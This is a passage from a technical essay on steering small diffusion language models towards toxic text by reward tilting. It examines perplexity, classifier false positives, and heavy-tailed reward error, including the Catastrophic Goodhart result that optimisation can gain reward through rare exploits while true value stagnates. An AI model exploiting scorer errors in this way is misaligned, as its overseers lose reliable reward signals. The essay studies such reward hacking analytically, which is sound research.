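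| Nested, fully adapted | 4 | 40% | 39% | 43 | not given |
| Ordinary resampling | 8 | 57% | 48% | 47 | 26/71 |
| Nested | 8 | 70% | 56% | 38 | 26/70 |
| Nested, fully adapted | 8 | 68% | 60% | 39 | 26/71 |

The nested rows use eight candidates per particle, and all the particle methods use four previews. Adding particles helped most. Going from one candidate to eight also helped, but 32 candidates were no better than 16.

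The perplexity column most likely reports separate runs in which the paper steers MDLM towards low perplexity, so it is not evidence that the toxic texts stayed fluent. Best-of-n selects from ordinary MDLM texts, and selecting for toxicity should not cut their perplexity from 85 to 55.

The toxic rate fell as the classifier scored a longer stretch of text. With eight particles, the rates for windows of 50, 100 and 300 tokens were 57%, 40% and 29% under ordinary resampling, and 70%, 50% and 30% under nested sampling. The fully adapted version's rate fell less, from 68% to 51% and 47%. The 50-token rates match the eight-particle rows above, so those rows probably also use a 50-token window.

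Yadala Chanchu and colleagues attribute the decline to toxicity becoming rarer and harder to predict over a longer stretch. Early previews are then poor predictors of the final score, so resampling based on them is close to random. The number of steps may also matter. If they kept 50 steps for 300 tokens, the model had to fill in at least six tokens at a time, each without seeing the others.

Guidance checks at every step are slow, and a sampler can skip most of them if it chooses the remaining ones well. In *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run a few texts with full guidance, record how the expected exponentiated reward changes, and use this to choose which steps to guide. In their toxic-text test, guiding only 15 steps reduced the time per generation from 204 seconds to 38, and the ratio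 of unique toxic texts hardly changed (0.99 against 1.00). They used the whole path as their standard because a single check at the end, though correct with unlimited particles, leaves a small sampler with many copies of a few texts that happened to score well.

### When the text stays fluent

When the base model is the proposal, the sampler only decides which texts to continue, so steering changed perplexity little. Singhal and colleagues measured 66 to 79 for MDLM with steering and 79 without, and 22 to 27 for SSD-LM with steering and 22 without. Ou and colleagues measured 117 to 134 with steering and 121 without.

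The drop in perplexity from 79.2 to 65.7 in the strongest MDLM setting is weak evidence that steering made the text more fluent. Best-of-8 only selects among unaltered MDLM texts, and the texts it selected had a perplexity of 89.5. Since selection alone can shift perplexity by ten points, a drop of 13 need not mean that fluency improved.

Steering the choice of words with gradients is more likely than resampling to make text less fluent. Gradient guidance made 18% of SSD-LM's texts toxic and raised perplexity from 21.9 to 39.5, whereas resampling with eight particles made 27% toxic at a perplexity of 23.8. Singhal and colleagues report only one guidance strength, so weaker guidance might have produced text that was more fluent but less often toxic. On MDLM, the gradient proposal alone raised perplexity from 121 to 217. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the text, but replacing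 one word with another is a large change, so guidance can favour words that raise the predicted score but do not fit the sentence.

Correct weights repair most of this damage. If the gradient raises the probability of an ill-fitting word from 0.1% to 10%, the correction divides the text's weight by 100. Unless the word raises the expected final weight by a similar factor, resampling will probably drop the text. The results of Ou and colleagues for the gradient proposal fit this explanation well:

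| Particles | Toxic (steering classifier) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 216.7 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 199.9 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 137.8 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 132.1 |
| 16 | 98.7% | 121.7 |

With 16 particles, perplexity was back at the level of unsteered text, and nearly every text was toxic. More computation increased both toxicity and fluency, so there was no trade-off between them here.

Retraining the model can make it settle on a few phrases that always score well. Kim and colleagues trained a twist for masked diffusion and compared it with d1 and DRAKES, two methods that retrain the model itself. At comparable rewards, texts from each retrained model overlapped more with one another and had higher perplexity than texts from the base model steered by the twist. For the same running time, the twist also gave higher scores on both toxicity classifiers than best-of-n or resampling with previews.

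### What perplexity misses

Repetition can greatly lower perplexity. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a varied 50-token text a probability of 1/100, so the perplexity is 100. If the text instead repeats its first ten tokens four more times, and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity falls to 2.7, far below that of most good prose.

The trained proposal of Ou and colleagues shows how perplexity could mislead as a measure of fluency. With 16 particles, it had the lowest perplexity of any method they tested, 114.2, and also the lowest diversity. Judged by perplexity alone, it would be more fluent than the unsteered model. The paper prints one example per method and describes the trained proposal's output as coherent, but the example for resampling with that proposal uses one swear word six times in about 70 words and soon becomes ungrammatical.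 A single example is weak evidence, and MDLM's unsteered example rambles too, but the trained proposal's example does not seem the more fluent of the two.

Singhal and colleagues ran a more systematic test, because they also steered for text quality and measured grammar separately. They measured it with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. They used four particles and λ = 10.

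| Text source | Perplexity | Acceptable to the CoLA classifier | Dist-1/2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, unsteered | 79.2 | 30.0% | 56/91/94 |
| MDLM, steered by three-word sequences | 37.2 | 35.3% | 49/85/92 |
| MDLM, steered by the CoLA classifier | 69.6 | 68.3% | 58/88/91 |
| SSD-LM, unsteered | 21.9 | 67.7% | 46/82/91 |
| SSD-LM, steered by GPT-2's perplexity | 11.3 | 85.0% | 40/73/85 |
| GPT2-medium, unsteered | 13.8 | 85.3% | 53/90/94 |

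Favouring common three-word sequences more than halved MDLM's perplexity but hardly improved its grammar. Steering by the CoLA classifier more than doubled the share of acceptable texts but lowered perplexity by only 12%. Some of that gain in acceptability may come from exploiting the classifier, which both steered and scored the texts. Even so, choosing between the two versions of MDLM by perplexity alone would favour the less grammatical one.

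SSD-LM steered by GPT-2's perplexity achieved lower perplexity than GPT2-medium, an autoregressive model of the same size. Its text was about as grammatical but much less varied, so much of its advantage probably comes from safe, repetitive wording. Evaluations should therefore report perplexity and diversity together, and treat a fall in both as a warning sign.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Unsteered MDLM had a perplexity of 79.2, 85.3 or 121.1, depending on the study. All three studies used GPT2-XL as the reference, but their text lengths and numbers of steps differed. SSD-LM's low perplexity is also partly due to its settings, because at each position it drew only from the most probable words that together make up 20% of the probability, which makes text more predictable. Diversity scores depend on the amount of text measured, since words recur more often in a larger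 sample.

Average perplexity can also look normal when the texts have two opposite faults. If half the texts are repetitive, with a perplexity of 10, and the other half are garbled, with a perplexity of 148, the average is 79, the same as for ordinary MDLM text.

Steered samples should read like the toxic texts MDLM produces without steering, rather than like its ordinary text. Only one of the 300 unsteered texts was toxic, but the model is small enough that sampling without steering until 100 toxic texts have been collected is feasible. Someone could then read the steered and unsteered toxic texts side by side without knowing which was which.

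### A stronger target than toxicity

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues used a log-probability as the reward and set λ = 10, a much stronger tilt than conditioning on toxicity (λ = 1). Their target weights each text by P^10, where P is the classifier's probability that the text is toxic. A text at P = 0.99 gets about twice the weight of a borderline text at P = 0.5 under conditioning, and more than 900 times the weight at λ = 10. The samples therefore represent the texts that the classifier rates most likely to be toxic, and largely exclude the milder insults that the model also writes.

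Returning only the top-scoring particle favours high-scoring text even more strongly. Suppose the eight final particles were independent samples from the base model conditioned on toxicity, and 10% of such texts were crude threats, which the classifier scores highest. A single sample would be a threat 10% of the time, but the top-scoring of the eight would be a threat 57% of the time.

In the study by Singhal and colleagues, a run counts as toxic if at least one of its eight final texts, or particles, is toxic. The headline rate of 69.7% therefore means that between 8.7% and 69.7% of all particles were toxic. The true share is probably towards the upper end, because resampling tends to make the particles in a run similar. Still, someone who kept all eight particles, or drew one by weight, should expect a rate below 69.7%.

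A high toxic rate does not show that a sampler has reached its target, either. In the nested experiments, every text the classifier does not flag has P below 0.5 and so a weight below 1/1,024, and most harmless texts score far lower. The exact target would be almost entirely toxic, so the 70% rate fell well short of it. This under-steering fits with the large gains from adding particles.

The results of Ou and colleagues are harder to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the reward is the classifier's probability or its logarithm. If it is the probability, the largest possible weight at λ = 5 is e^5, or 148. With a base rate of 0.8%, the exact tilt could then make at most about 54% of texts toxic, and rates of 95% to 100% would overshoot it. The trained proposal or a preference for the best particle could cause this. If the reward is the log-probability, nearly all texts in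 the target distribution are toxic, and the 27% from ordinary resampling falls far short.

### Fifteen prompts, one behaviour and a larger model

With only 15 prompts, the precision of these figures depends on how much the prompts differ. If all 300 texts were independent, 209 toxic ones would give a 95% interval of about 64% to 75%. If the texts from each prompt all succeeded or failed together, there would be only 15 independent results, and the interval would be about 46% to 93%. The correct width is somewhere between these two, but the averages are not enough to determine it, because a few easy prompts could account for much of the success.

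Toxicity is also a favourable test case because a classifier can often recognise it in a few words. The results for 300-token windows show how quickly steering weakens when the score depends on more text. A behaviour such as giving subtly wrong advice over a long answer would show far fewer early signs.

MDLM is also a very small model. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also steered LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model almost 50 times as large. The method masks some words again, has the model refill them, and accepts or rejects the result according to the change in score. It can therefore replace words that ordinary masked diffusion would keep to the end. The reward was the steering classifier's probability of toxicity, and the experiments used the same prompts and number of texts as those of Singhal and colleagues.

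For the same product of rounds and candidates, several rounds of refinement worked much better on LLaDA-8B than one large round:

| Rounds of refinement | Candidates per round | Toxic texts from LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 22.2% |
| 4 | 8 | 46.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 54.0% |
| 16 | 2 | 48.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 34.3% |

The timing of refinement also mattered. On MDLM, 7% of texts were toxic when Lee and colleagues concentrated refinement near the start, 38% when they concentrated it near the end, and 65% when they spread it evenly. Most positions are still masked near the start, so words filled in later can easily undo its effect.

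These results are good evidence that toxicity steering can work on a model with eight billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about fluency, since the rates come only from the steering classifier. Lee and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, rewarding LLaDA-8B for harmless continuations of 15 highly toxic prompts. With four times the computation of ordinary sampling, the toxic rate fell below 10%. They noticed that the model often avoided a toxic rating by completing the sentence as if quoting someone else, which lowers the toxicity score even when the prompt's offensive words remain in the text.

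## False positives when the behaviour is rare

The toxicity experiments count a text as toxic when a classifier flags it. Premise 3 also requires that the flagged texts actually be toxic. A classifier that labels 99% of all texts correctly can still fail this requirement badly when the behaviour is rare, because even a small error rate on the many harmless texts produces more false positives than there are real cases.

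### How many flagged texts are real cases

The answer depends on the base rate π, the detection rate d (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags) and the false-positive rate f (the share of harmless texts that it flags):

share of flagged texts that are toxic = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the base rate is 0.3%, the detection rate 90% and the false-positive rate 1%. In a million ordinary samples, the classifier then flags 2,700 of the 3,000 toxic texts and 9,970 of the 997,000 harmless ones. Only 21% of the 12,670 flagged texts are toxic.

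| Base rate | False-positive rate | Toxic texts flagged per million samples | Harmless texts flagged per million samples | Share of flagged texts that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21% |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 2,700 | 997 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The detection rate is 90% in every row. Raising it to 100% hardly helps, since the 21% in the second row would become 23%. The false-positive rate matters more, because it has to be below roughly π × d for real cases to outnumber false ones. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that means fewer than 0.9 false alarms per million harmless texts. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier is this good, testers would have to run it on more than three million harmless texts without a single error.

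Published tests of toxicity classifiers are far smaller. TextDetox's *xlmr large toxicity classifier* is the held-out classifier in all three main steering studies. Its developers report 96.5% precision and recall in English, on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The English part of the dataset has 5,000 texts and the developers set aside a fifth of it for testing, so the test contained about 500 harmless texts. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, which is 17 or 18 of the harmless texts. At the same error rates, if only 0.3% of texts were toxic, only 7.7% of the texts the classifier flagged would be toxic.

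Error rates measured on online comments may not apply to a model's writing. s-nlp reports an F1 score of 0.76 for the steering classifier. If precision and recall are both 76%, and a tenth of the test comments are toxic, the false-positive rate on comments is 2.7%. The classifier flagged 0.3% of MDLM's unsteered texts in one study and 0.8% in another, so its false-positive rate on MDLM's writing must be lower than 2.7%. But we don't know how many of the flagged texts were toxic.

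### Why a stronger tilt does not help a yes-or-no score

Tilting with a yes-or-no score multiplies the probability of every flagged text by the same factor, e^λ. The 2,700 toxic texts and the 9,970 harmless ones therefore keep their ratio, and 21% of the flagged texts are toxic at every tilt strength.

With a perfect score, λ = 5.81 makes half of all samples toxic, as calculated earlier. When the score comes from the imperfect classifier above, the classifier flags 81% of samples at the same λ, but only 17% of all samples are toxic. As λ grows, the flagged share approaches 100% and the toxic share approaches 21%.

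More computation doesn't help either. Adding particles brings the sampler closer to the exact tilt, which itself has the wrong ratio. Running the classifier again on the finished texts doesn't help either, because it will give the same results.

Premises 1 and 2 both hold in this example. The harmless flagged texts are the model's own fluent writing, in their original proportions, so their perplexity and diversity would look normal.

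### What a graded score has to do

A graded score can improve on a yes-or-no flag because it distinguishes among the flagged texts. The tilt still multiplies the probabilities of texts with equal scores by the same factor, so it can't change the ratio of toxic to harmless texts at any given score. It can only shift probability towards higher scores, which raises the overall share of toxic texts if the ratio of toxic to harmless texts is higher there.

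The derivative of the toxic share with respect to λ equals the covariance, within the tilted distribution, between the score and a variable that is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones. A stronger tilt therefore raises the toxic share as long as this covariance is positive, meaning that higher-scoring texts are still more likely to be toxic among the texts the tilt already favours. If the ratio of toxic to harmless texts rises with the score across its whole range, every increase in λ raises the toxic share.

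Average accuracy isn't enough to determine whether this is so. The three classifiers below all flag 2,700 toxic and 9,970 harmless texts per million, but they divide the flagged texts differently between a medium score (r = 1) and a high score (r = 2). Unflagged texts have r = 0.

| Ratio of toxic to harmless at the top | Medium score: toxic / harmless | High score: toxic / harmless | Toxic share at λ = 5 | Toxic share at λ = 10 |
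|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 700 / 9,770 | 2,000 / 200 | 87% | 91% |
| Stays the same | 2,160 / 7,976 | 540 / 1,994 | 21% | 21% |
| Falls | 2,698 / 9,870 | 2 / 100 | 9% | 2% |

With the third classifier, raising λ from 5 to 10 increases the flagged share from 81% to nearly 100% but cuts the toxic share by three quarters. This happens because the classifier wrongly flags about 100 harmless texts in a million, which an ordinary test set would probably miss.

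If a classifier outputs probabilities, 99% of the texts it rates at 0.99 should be toxic, but only when toxic texts are as common as they were in its training data. TextDetox trained on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless English texts. With that mixture, a rating of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If only 0.3% of texts are toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same as in training, we have to divide the odds by 332. A rating of 0.99 then means a 23% chance that the text is toxic, and a rating of 0.9999 means a 97% chance.

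When Singhal and colleagues retrained the steering classifier for SSD-LM, they gave the harmless examples 99 times as much weight as the toxic ones to account for how rare toxic text is. However, the original classifier had labelled the examples, so the retrained one also learned to reproduce the original's mistakes.

The scale of the reward determines how much of this information the tilt uses. If the reward is the log-probability and λ = 10, as in two of the main studies, a text rated 0.9999 gets only 10% more weight than one rated 0.99, although in the example above it is about four times as likely to be toxic. The log-probability therefore barely distinguishes between texts that the classifier rates highly. With the logit, even λ = 1 would give the higher-rated text 101 times the weight. The logit makes better use of a reliable classifier, but it sets no upper limit on the weight a single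 overrated text can gain.

### Two classifiers on the same texts

None of the three main studies has human labels for its texts, so the best available evidence on false positives comes from comparing the classifier used for steering with the held-out one. The two disagree even before steering. In Singhal and colleagues' study, the steering classifier flagged one text in 300 as toxic and the held-out classifier flagged seven. In Ou and colleagues' study, the rates were 0.8% and 5.2%.

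The held-out classifier may call texts toxic more readily than the steering classifier does. Half the texts it learned from were toxic, whereas most of the steering classifier's training comments were probably harmless. It could also be wrong about most of the texts it flagged. At its test-set error rate, it would flag 3.5% of MDLM's texts even if none were toxic, which is more than the 2.3% in the first study.

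Steering changes the comparison. The table gives the rates that Ou and colleagues report, with the steering classifier's first and the held-out classifier's second.

| Particles | Base model as proposal | Gradient proposal | Trained proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% / 5.2% | 58.0% / 58.3% | 63.7% / 75.7% |
| 2 | 1.0% / 5.3% | 74.3% / 68.7% | 84.7% / 90.3% |
| 4 | 10.3% / 26.3% | 85.0% / 76.3% | 98.3% / 99.0% |
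| 8 | 26.7% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 86.3% | 100.0% / 99.7% |
| 16 | 52.3% / 54.7% | 98.7% / 88.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |

With the base model as the proposal, the held-out classifier always gives a higher toxicity rate than the steering classifier, but the gap shrinks from 16 points with four particles to 2 points with 16. With the gradient proposal, the two rates start out equal, and the steering classifier's rate then becomes higher by up to 11 points. Singhal and colleagues also found that the steering classifier's rate went from lower to higher. For MDLM, the steering and held-out classifiers gave 22.0% and 28.3% in the weakest setting with steering, and 69.7% and 57.3% in the strongest. In the experiments of Yadala Chanchu and colleagues, ordinary resampling with 16 previews gave corresponding rates of 31% and 36% with four particles, and 67% and 59% with eight.

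The two classifiers must rank some texts differently, because a difference in thresholds can't explain the reversal. If they ranked all texts in the same order and the held-out classifier had the lower threshold, it would flag everything the steering classifier flags, so its rate could never be lower.

The steering classifier flags a larger share of the steered texts than the held-out classifier does because steering selects for the steering classifier's errors. Suppose that, in a batch of ordinary texts, both classifiers flag the same 200 toxic texts, and each also flags 50 harmless texts that the other doesn't. They are equally good, and each flags 250 texts. If we keep only the texts that the steering classifier flags, its rate is 100%, while the held-out classifier flags 200 of the 250, or 80%. The kept texts include all 50 of the steering classifier's false positives and none of the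 held-out classifier's. Singhal and colleagues strengthened this effect by returning only the highest-scoring particle of each run.

Both explanations probably apply. The lower bar dominates when steering is weak, and selection on errors matters more as steering gets stronger. The trained proposal doesn't fit this pattern, since the held-out classifier measured more toxicity at rates of 64% and 85%, and the two classifiers' results were practically equal above that. If most of the proposal's texts contain as much swearing as the printed example, any classifier trained on online comments is likely to flag them, so the two classifiers would rarely differ.

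Sampling noise can account for some of the smaller gaps. The rates of 22.0% and 28.3% correspond to 66 and 85 texts out of 300, and if the classifiers mostly flagged different texts, a gap of 19 could easily be chance. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 69.7% and 57.3%, which correspond to 209 and 172 texts. Even if the two classifiers disagreed about as many texts as these totals allow, the gap of 37 would be 2.5 standard errors, provided that the texts are independent.

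A result from Yadala Chanchu and colleagues is harder to interpret. When they increased the candidates per particle from 16 to 32 in the fully adapted version of nested sampling, the steering classifier's rate fell only from 74% to 71%, but the held-out rate fell from 66% to 51%. More selection on the steering classifier's errors would widen the gap like this. But if each figure comes from a single set of 150 texts, its margin of error is about eight points either way, and in the ordinary nested version the held-out rate fell only from 62% to 55%.

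The totals also imply that, in the strongest setting of Singhal and colleagues, the held-out classifier rejected at least 37 of the 209 texts (18%) that the steering classifier flagged. The true number may be much higher, because any texts that only the held-out classifier flagged would offset some of the rejections in the totals. A table of how many texts were flagged by both classifiers, by each one alone and by neither would give the true number and be easy to publish.

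### What agreement between the classifiers can establish

In the example with a 0.3% base rate, 21% of the texts flagged by the steering classifier are toxic. Suppose a second, held-out classifier, also with 90% detection and 1% false positives, checks those texts. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags 20% of them, and 96% of the texts it flags are toxic. If it instead repeats half of the first classifier's false positives, it flags 58%, and only 33% of the texts it flags are toxic. The 58% rate would look reassuring, although the share of toxic texts is still 21%.

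The two classifiers in the steering studies are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Both the steering classifier and the held-out one were trained on Jigsaw data. TextDetox's other English source is a dataset from Unitary AI, which built classifiers, including *unbiased toxic roberta*, on data from the same Jigsaw competitions. Some comments may therefore appear in both training sets. The networks are also related, since one is RoBERTa and the other is its multilingual version.

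Checking with this held-out classifier can expose mistakes specific to one network or training run. But if the Jigsaw labellers tended to mark a certain kind of harmless comment as toxic, both classifiers have probably learned to do the same, and we can't detect that mistake from their agreement.

We can correct the held-out rate for the classifier's own errors. If it flags a share h of the steered texts, the toxic share is (h − f)/(d − f), where f is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags and d is the share of toxic texts it catches. With h = 57.3% and the error rates from the test set, this gives 58%, which is barely a change. But the harmless steered texts are mostly ones that fooled a similar classifier, so the held-out classifier should wrongly flag them more often than ordinary harmless texts. If it wrongly flags 30% of them, the toxic share is 41%, and if it wrongly flags half,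 the share is 16%. We can't tell from the published rates which of these figures is closest, so a held-out classifier is more useful for casting doubt on a result than for confirming it.

### Where people reject high scores

The best-known evidence from human raters comes from attempts to make models less toxic. Welbl et al. (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, applied several such methods and compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. The methods easily improved the automatic scores, but after the strongest methods were applied, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained.

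This would follow from the lower base rate even if the classifier's error rates had not changed. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. When 5% of all texts are toxic, 83% of flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic texts to 0.1%, that share falls to 8%, because most of the toxic texts are gone but there are about as many false alarms as before.

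We can't apply the raters' disagreement directly to tilted samples. The models they rated had been steered away from toxicity, while tilting steers towards it and produces many texts that are clearly toxic. But small pretrained models produce toxic text on only around 0.3% of innocuous prompts, which is low enough for false positives to be a large part of what tilting amplifies.

DeepMind's (2021) summary of this research describes text that raters found ambiguous, including sarcasm, news-style text about violence, and toxic language quoted neutrally or in order to disagree with it. Steered samples contain such text too. One example from Ou and colleagues, produced by resampling with the base model as the proposal, begins "Once upon a time" and turns into a news report in which a speaker describes the rape and torture of immigrants in camps. The passage insults nobody, and it is probably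 not toxic under Perspective API's definition, which refers to a rude or disrespectful comment.

Quotation can also cause false negatives. One output from LLaDA-8B avoided a toxic rating because it presented offensive words as somebody else's. A classifier trained on comments can therefore miss quoted abuse as well as flag a sober report about abuse. Fiction raises the same difficulty, and several of the 15 prompts, such as "Once upon a time", encourage the model to write fiction. The researcher has to decide whether a villain's threat makes a story toxic before measuring any error rate.

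### Errors that change what the model seems to say

False positives inflate a rate, and if they fall mainly on one kind of text, they also give a false picture of the model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces failures of detoxification to spurious correlations in toxicity datasets. For example, if many comments that mention a minority group are insults, a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. Welbl et al. found that detoxified models became worse at covering texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects.

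Tilting towards toxicity would reverse this error and produce too many such texts. Suppose 2% of the base model's texts mention a certain group harmlessly, and the classifier flags 5% of these but only 0.2% of other harmless texts. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.3%, but harmless mentions of the group make up a third of all false positives. If the classifier also flags toxic texts amounting to 0.27% of the model's output, these harmless mentions make up 18% of everything it flags, compared with 2% of the base model's texts. Someone who counted words in the steered texts could easily conclude that the model's toxicity is directed at that group, when the association comes from the classifier.

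The makers of toxicity datasets know about this problem. In its 2019 competition, Jigsaw asked for classifiers with less unintended bias around mentions of identity, and the steering classifier was trained partly on the competition's data. This may have reduced the bias, but a strong tilt could still exploit what remains.

### What a small human check would add

Reading the steered texts would reveal the false positives, and tilting keeps the number to read manageable. A hundred unsteered MDLM texts would usually contain no toxic text. If 21 of a hundred flagged texts from a steered run turned out to be toxic, the true share would be between about 14% and 30%, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful classifier from a useless one.

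The readers should not know which texts the classifier flagged, and some of the texts should be unflagged or come from the unsteered model. Each text needs several readers, since people disagree about what is toxic. It would also help to ask separately whether a text contains abusive language and whether its narrator endorses it, because a single yes-or-no label would hide cases of quotation and fiction.

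Sorting the texts by score before choosing which to read would be most informative. The exact tilt leaves the ratio of toxic to harmless texts unchanged at each score, so human ratings of steered texts at a given score also apply to the base model's texts at that score, as long as the sampler is accurate. Reading twenty-five texts from each of four score bands would show roughly whether the toxic share is still rising at the highest scores. If it has levelled off or started to fall, a stronger tilt will raise the classifier's rate without producing a larger share of toxic text.

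## Extreme scores and heavy-tailed reward error

The false positives in the previous section do harm because they are numerous. A kind of text that the base model writes once in a million samples can do as much harm if its score is high enough, because the tilt multiplies its probability by the exponential of that score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which sorts reward errors by their effect on training, lists a high score for an output of low true value as the best-known harmful error.

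To analyse such errors, we split the score of a text into its true value, which is the score a perfect scorer would give, and an error:

r(x) = v(x) + e(x)

### Three kinds of text

Suppose every text the base model writes is ordinary, toxic or meaningless. The scorer rates ordinary and toxic text correctly but badly overrates meaningless text.

| Text | Base probability | True value | Error | Score |
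|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxic | 0.003 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Meaningless | 0.000001 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The exact tilt then gives the following results:

| Tilt strength λ | Toxic | Meaningless | Average score | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.59 | 0.24 |
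| 0.64 | 5.1% | 25% | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 88% | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 99.7% | 19.9 | 13.8 |

The share of toxic samples peaks at about 5% when λ is about 0.64, where a quarter of the samples are already meaningless. At λ = 1, toxic text is rarer than in the base model, even though the average score kept rising as λ increased.

A text gains probability only while its score is above the current average. Toxic text scores 5, so its share peaks when the average reaches 5 and falls as meaningless text pulls the average higher. Under the exact tilt, a bad text with a middling score also gains probability at first and later loses it. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that policy-gradient training, which changes the model in small steps, can stall near such a text.

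By the same calculation as for the fluent and garbled insults earlier, meaningless text becomes more likely than toxic text once 15λ > ln 3,000 ≈ 8.0, or λ > 0.53. An error is therefore dangerous only if it is large compared with how rare the text is.

A normal test of the scorer would miss the problem. Score and true value have a correlation of 0.997 on samples from the base model, and a test set of 10,000 such samples has only a 1% chance of containing a meaningless text.

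A weak sampler would also miss the meaningless text. If we draw 1,000 texts from the base model and reweight them at λ = 1, the sample will almost certainly contain no meaningless text, and about 31% of the weight will fall on toxic text. With several million draws, nearly all the weight falls on meaningless text, so more computation makes the samples worse in this example.

Capping the score at 5 solves the problem in this example. Toxic and meaningless text then get the same multiplier, so meaningless text stays 3,000 times rarer than toxic text at every λ. At λ = 2, 98% of samples are toxic and 0.03% are meaningless. The cap works this well because it equals the score of the toxic text, which we would not normally know in advance.

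### Log-probabilities, logits and preference scores

A classifier's log-probability is already capped at zero. Suppose the classifier gives a toxic text a probability of 0.99 and a meaningless text a logit of 20. If the reward is the log-probability, tilting with λ = 10 raises the probability of the meaningless text relative to the toxic one by only 11%. If the reward is the logit, tilting multiplies that ratio by 4.9 million even at λ = 1.

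Preference scores have the same weakness as logits. They come from reward models, which developers usually train on pairs of answers, and the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. This training sets no maximum score.

The log-probability protects texts less when the classifier rates them lower. At λ = 10, a text with an undeserved top score can gain a factor of up to 1,024 over a text rated 0.5. The log-probability also has no lower limit, so a toxic text that the classifier wrongly rates at one in a million practically disappears. Even so, Singhal and colleagues and Yadala Chanchu and colleagues both steered with log-probabilities, so a few enormous scores cannot explain their results.

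### Light and heavy tails

The three-text example has a single, fixed error. More generally, errors of any size may occur, and the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error is light-tailed if the average of exp(λ × error) over the base model's texts is finite for some positive λ, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every positive λ.

| Distribution of the error | Average of exp(λ × error) | Tail |
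|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation σ | exp(λ²σ²/2) | light |
| Exponential: chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) | 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1, infinite from λ = 1 | light |
| Power law: chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x ≥ 1 | infinite for every λ > 0 | heavy |

Under the power law, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion, but at λ = 1 it multiplies the weight by at least e^1000. If the true value is also bounded, the normalising constant Z is infinite, so no tilted distribution exists.

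### The theorem on heavy-tailed error

Many developers hope that a KL penalty will limit the effect of reward errors by keeping the model close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it need not. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their argument has four premises:

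1. The score is the true value plus an error. The two may depend on each other.
2. The error makes the base model's scores heavy-tailed, and the scores have a finite average.
3. The true value is light-tailed.
4. The model writes by appending tokens, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts then corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

A model can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily small. As the divergence goes to zero, the model's average true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's.

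The proof constructs such a model by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scores above t to c/t, where c is a constant. With the power law above, c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from one in a billion to 1%. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original model. With a threshold of one million, the probability rises from 10^-18 to one in 100,000. The average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. A higher threshold requires less divergence because the model has to exceed it less often, and heavy-tailed scores do not become rare fast enough to offset this.

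The true value can't rise as much as the score, because its tail is light. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K nats can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). At 0.0003 nats, the limit is about 0.02σ. By the same bound, raising the average of a normally distributed score by 15 standard deviations would take at least 112 nats.

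The theorem shows that such models exist, but not whether training would produce one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence fixed, since the model can then raise its score further by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other outputs get worse.

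Replacing the exponential weight with a hard threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, and its tail is regular enough and sufficiently heavier than the true value's. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of texts scoring above t then approaches the base model's average as t grows. This happens because almost every text above a very high threshold got there through a huge error in its own score.

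### Why light tails are not enough

With light-tailed error, the outcome depends on whether the error is independent of the true value. If it is, the weight splits into two factors:

exp(λ r) = exp(λ v) × exp(λ e)

As long as the average of exp(λ × error) is finite, the true value and the error remain independent after tilting, and the true values have the distribution that a perfect score would have given them at the same λ. The error therefore does not reduce the true value, but tilting towards high errors moves the model further from the base model without any benefit.

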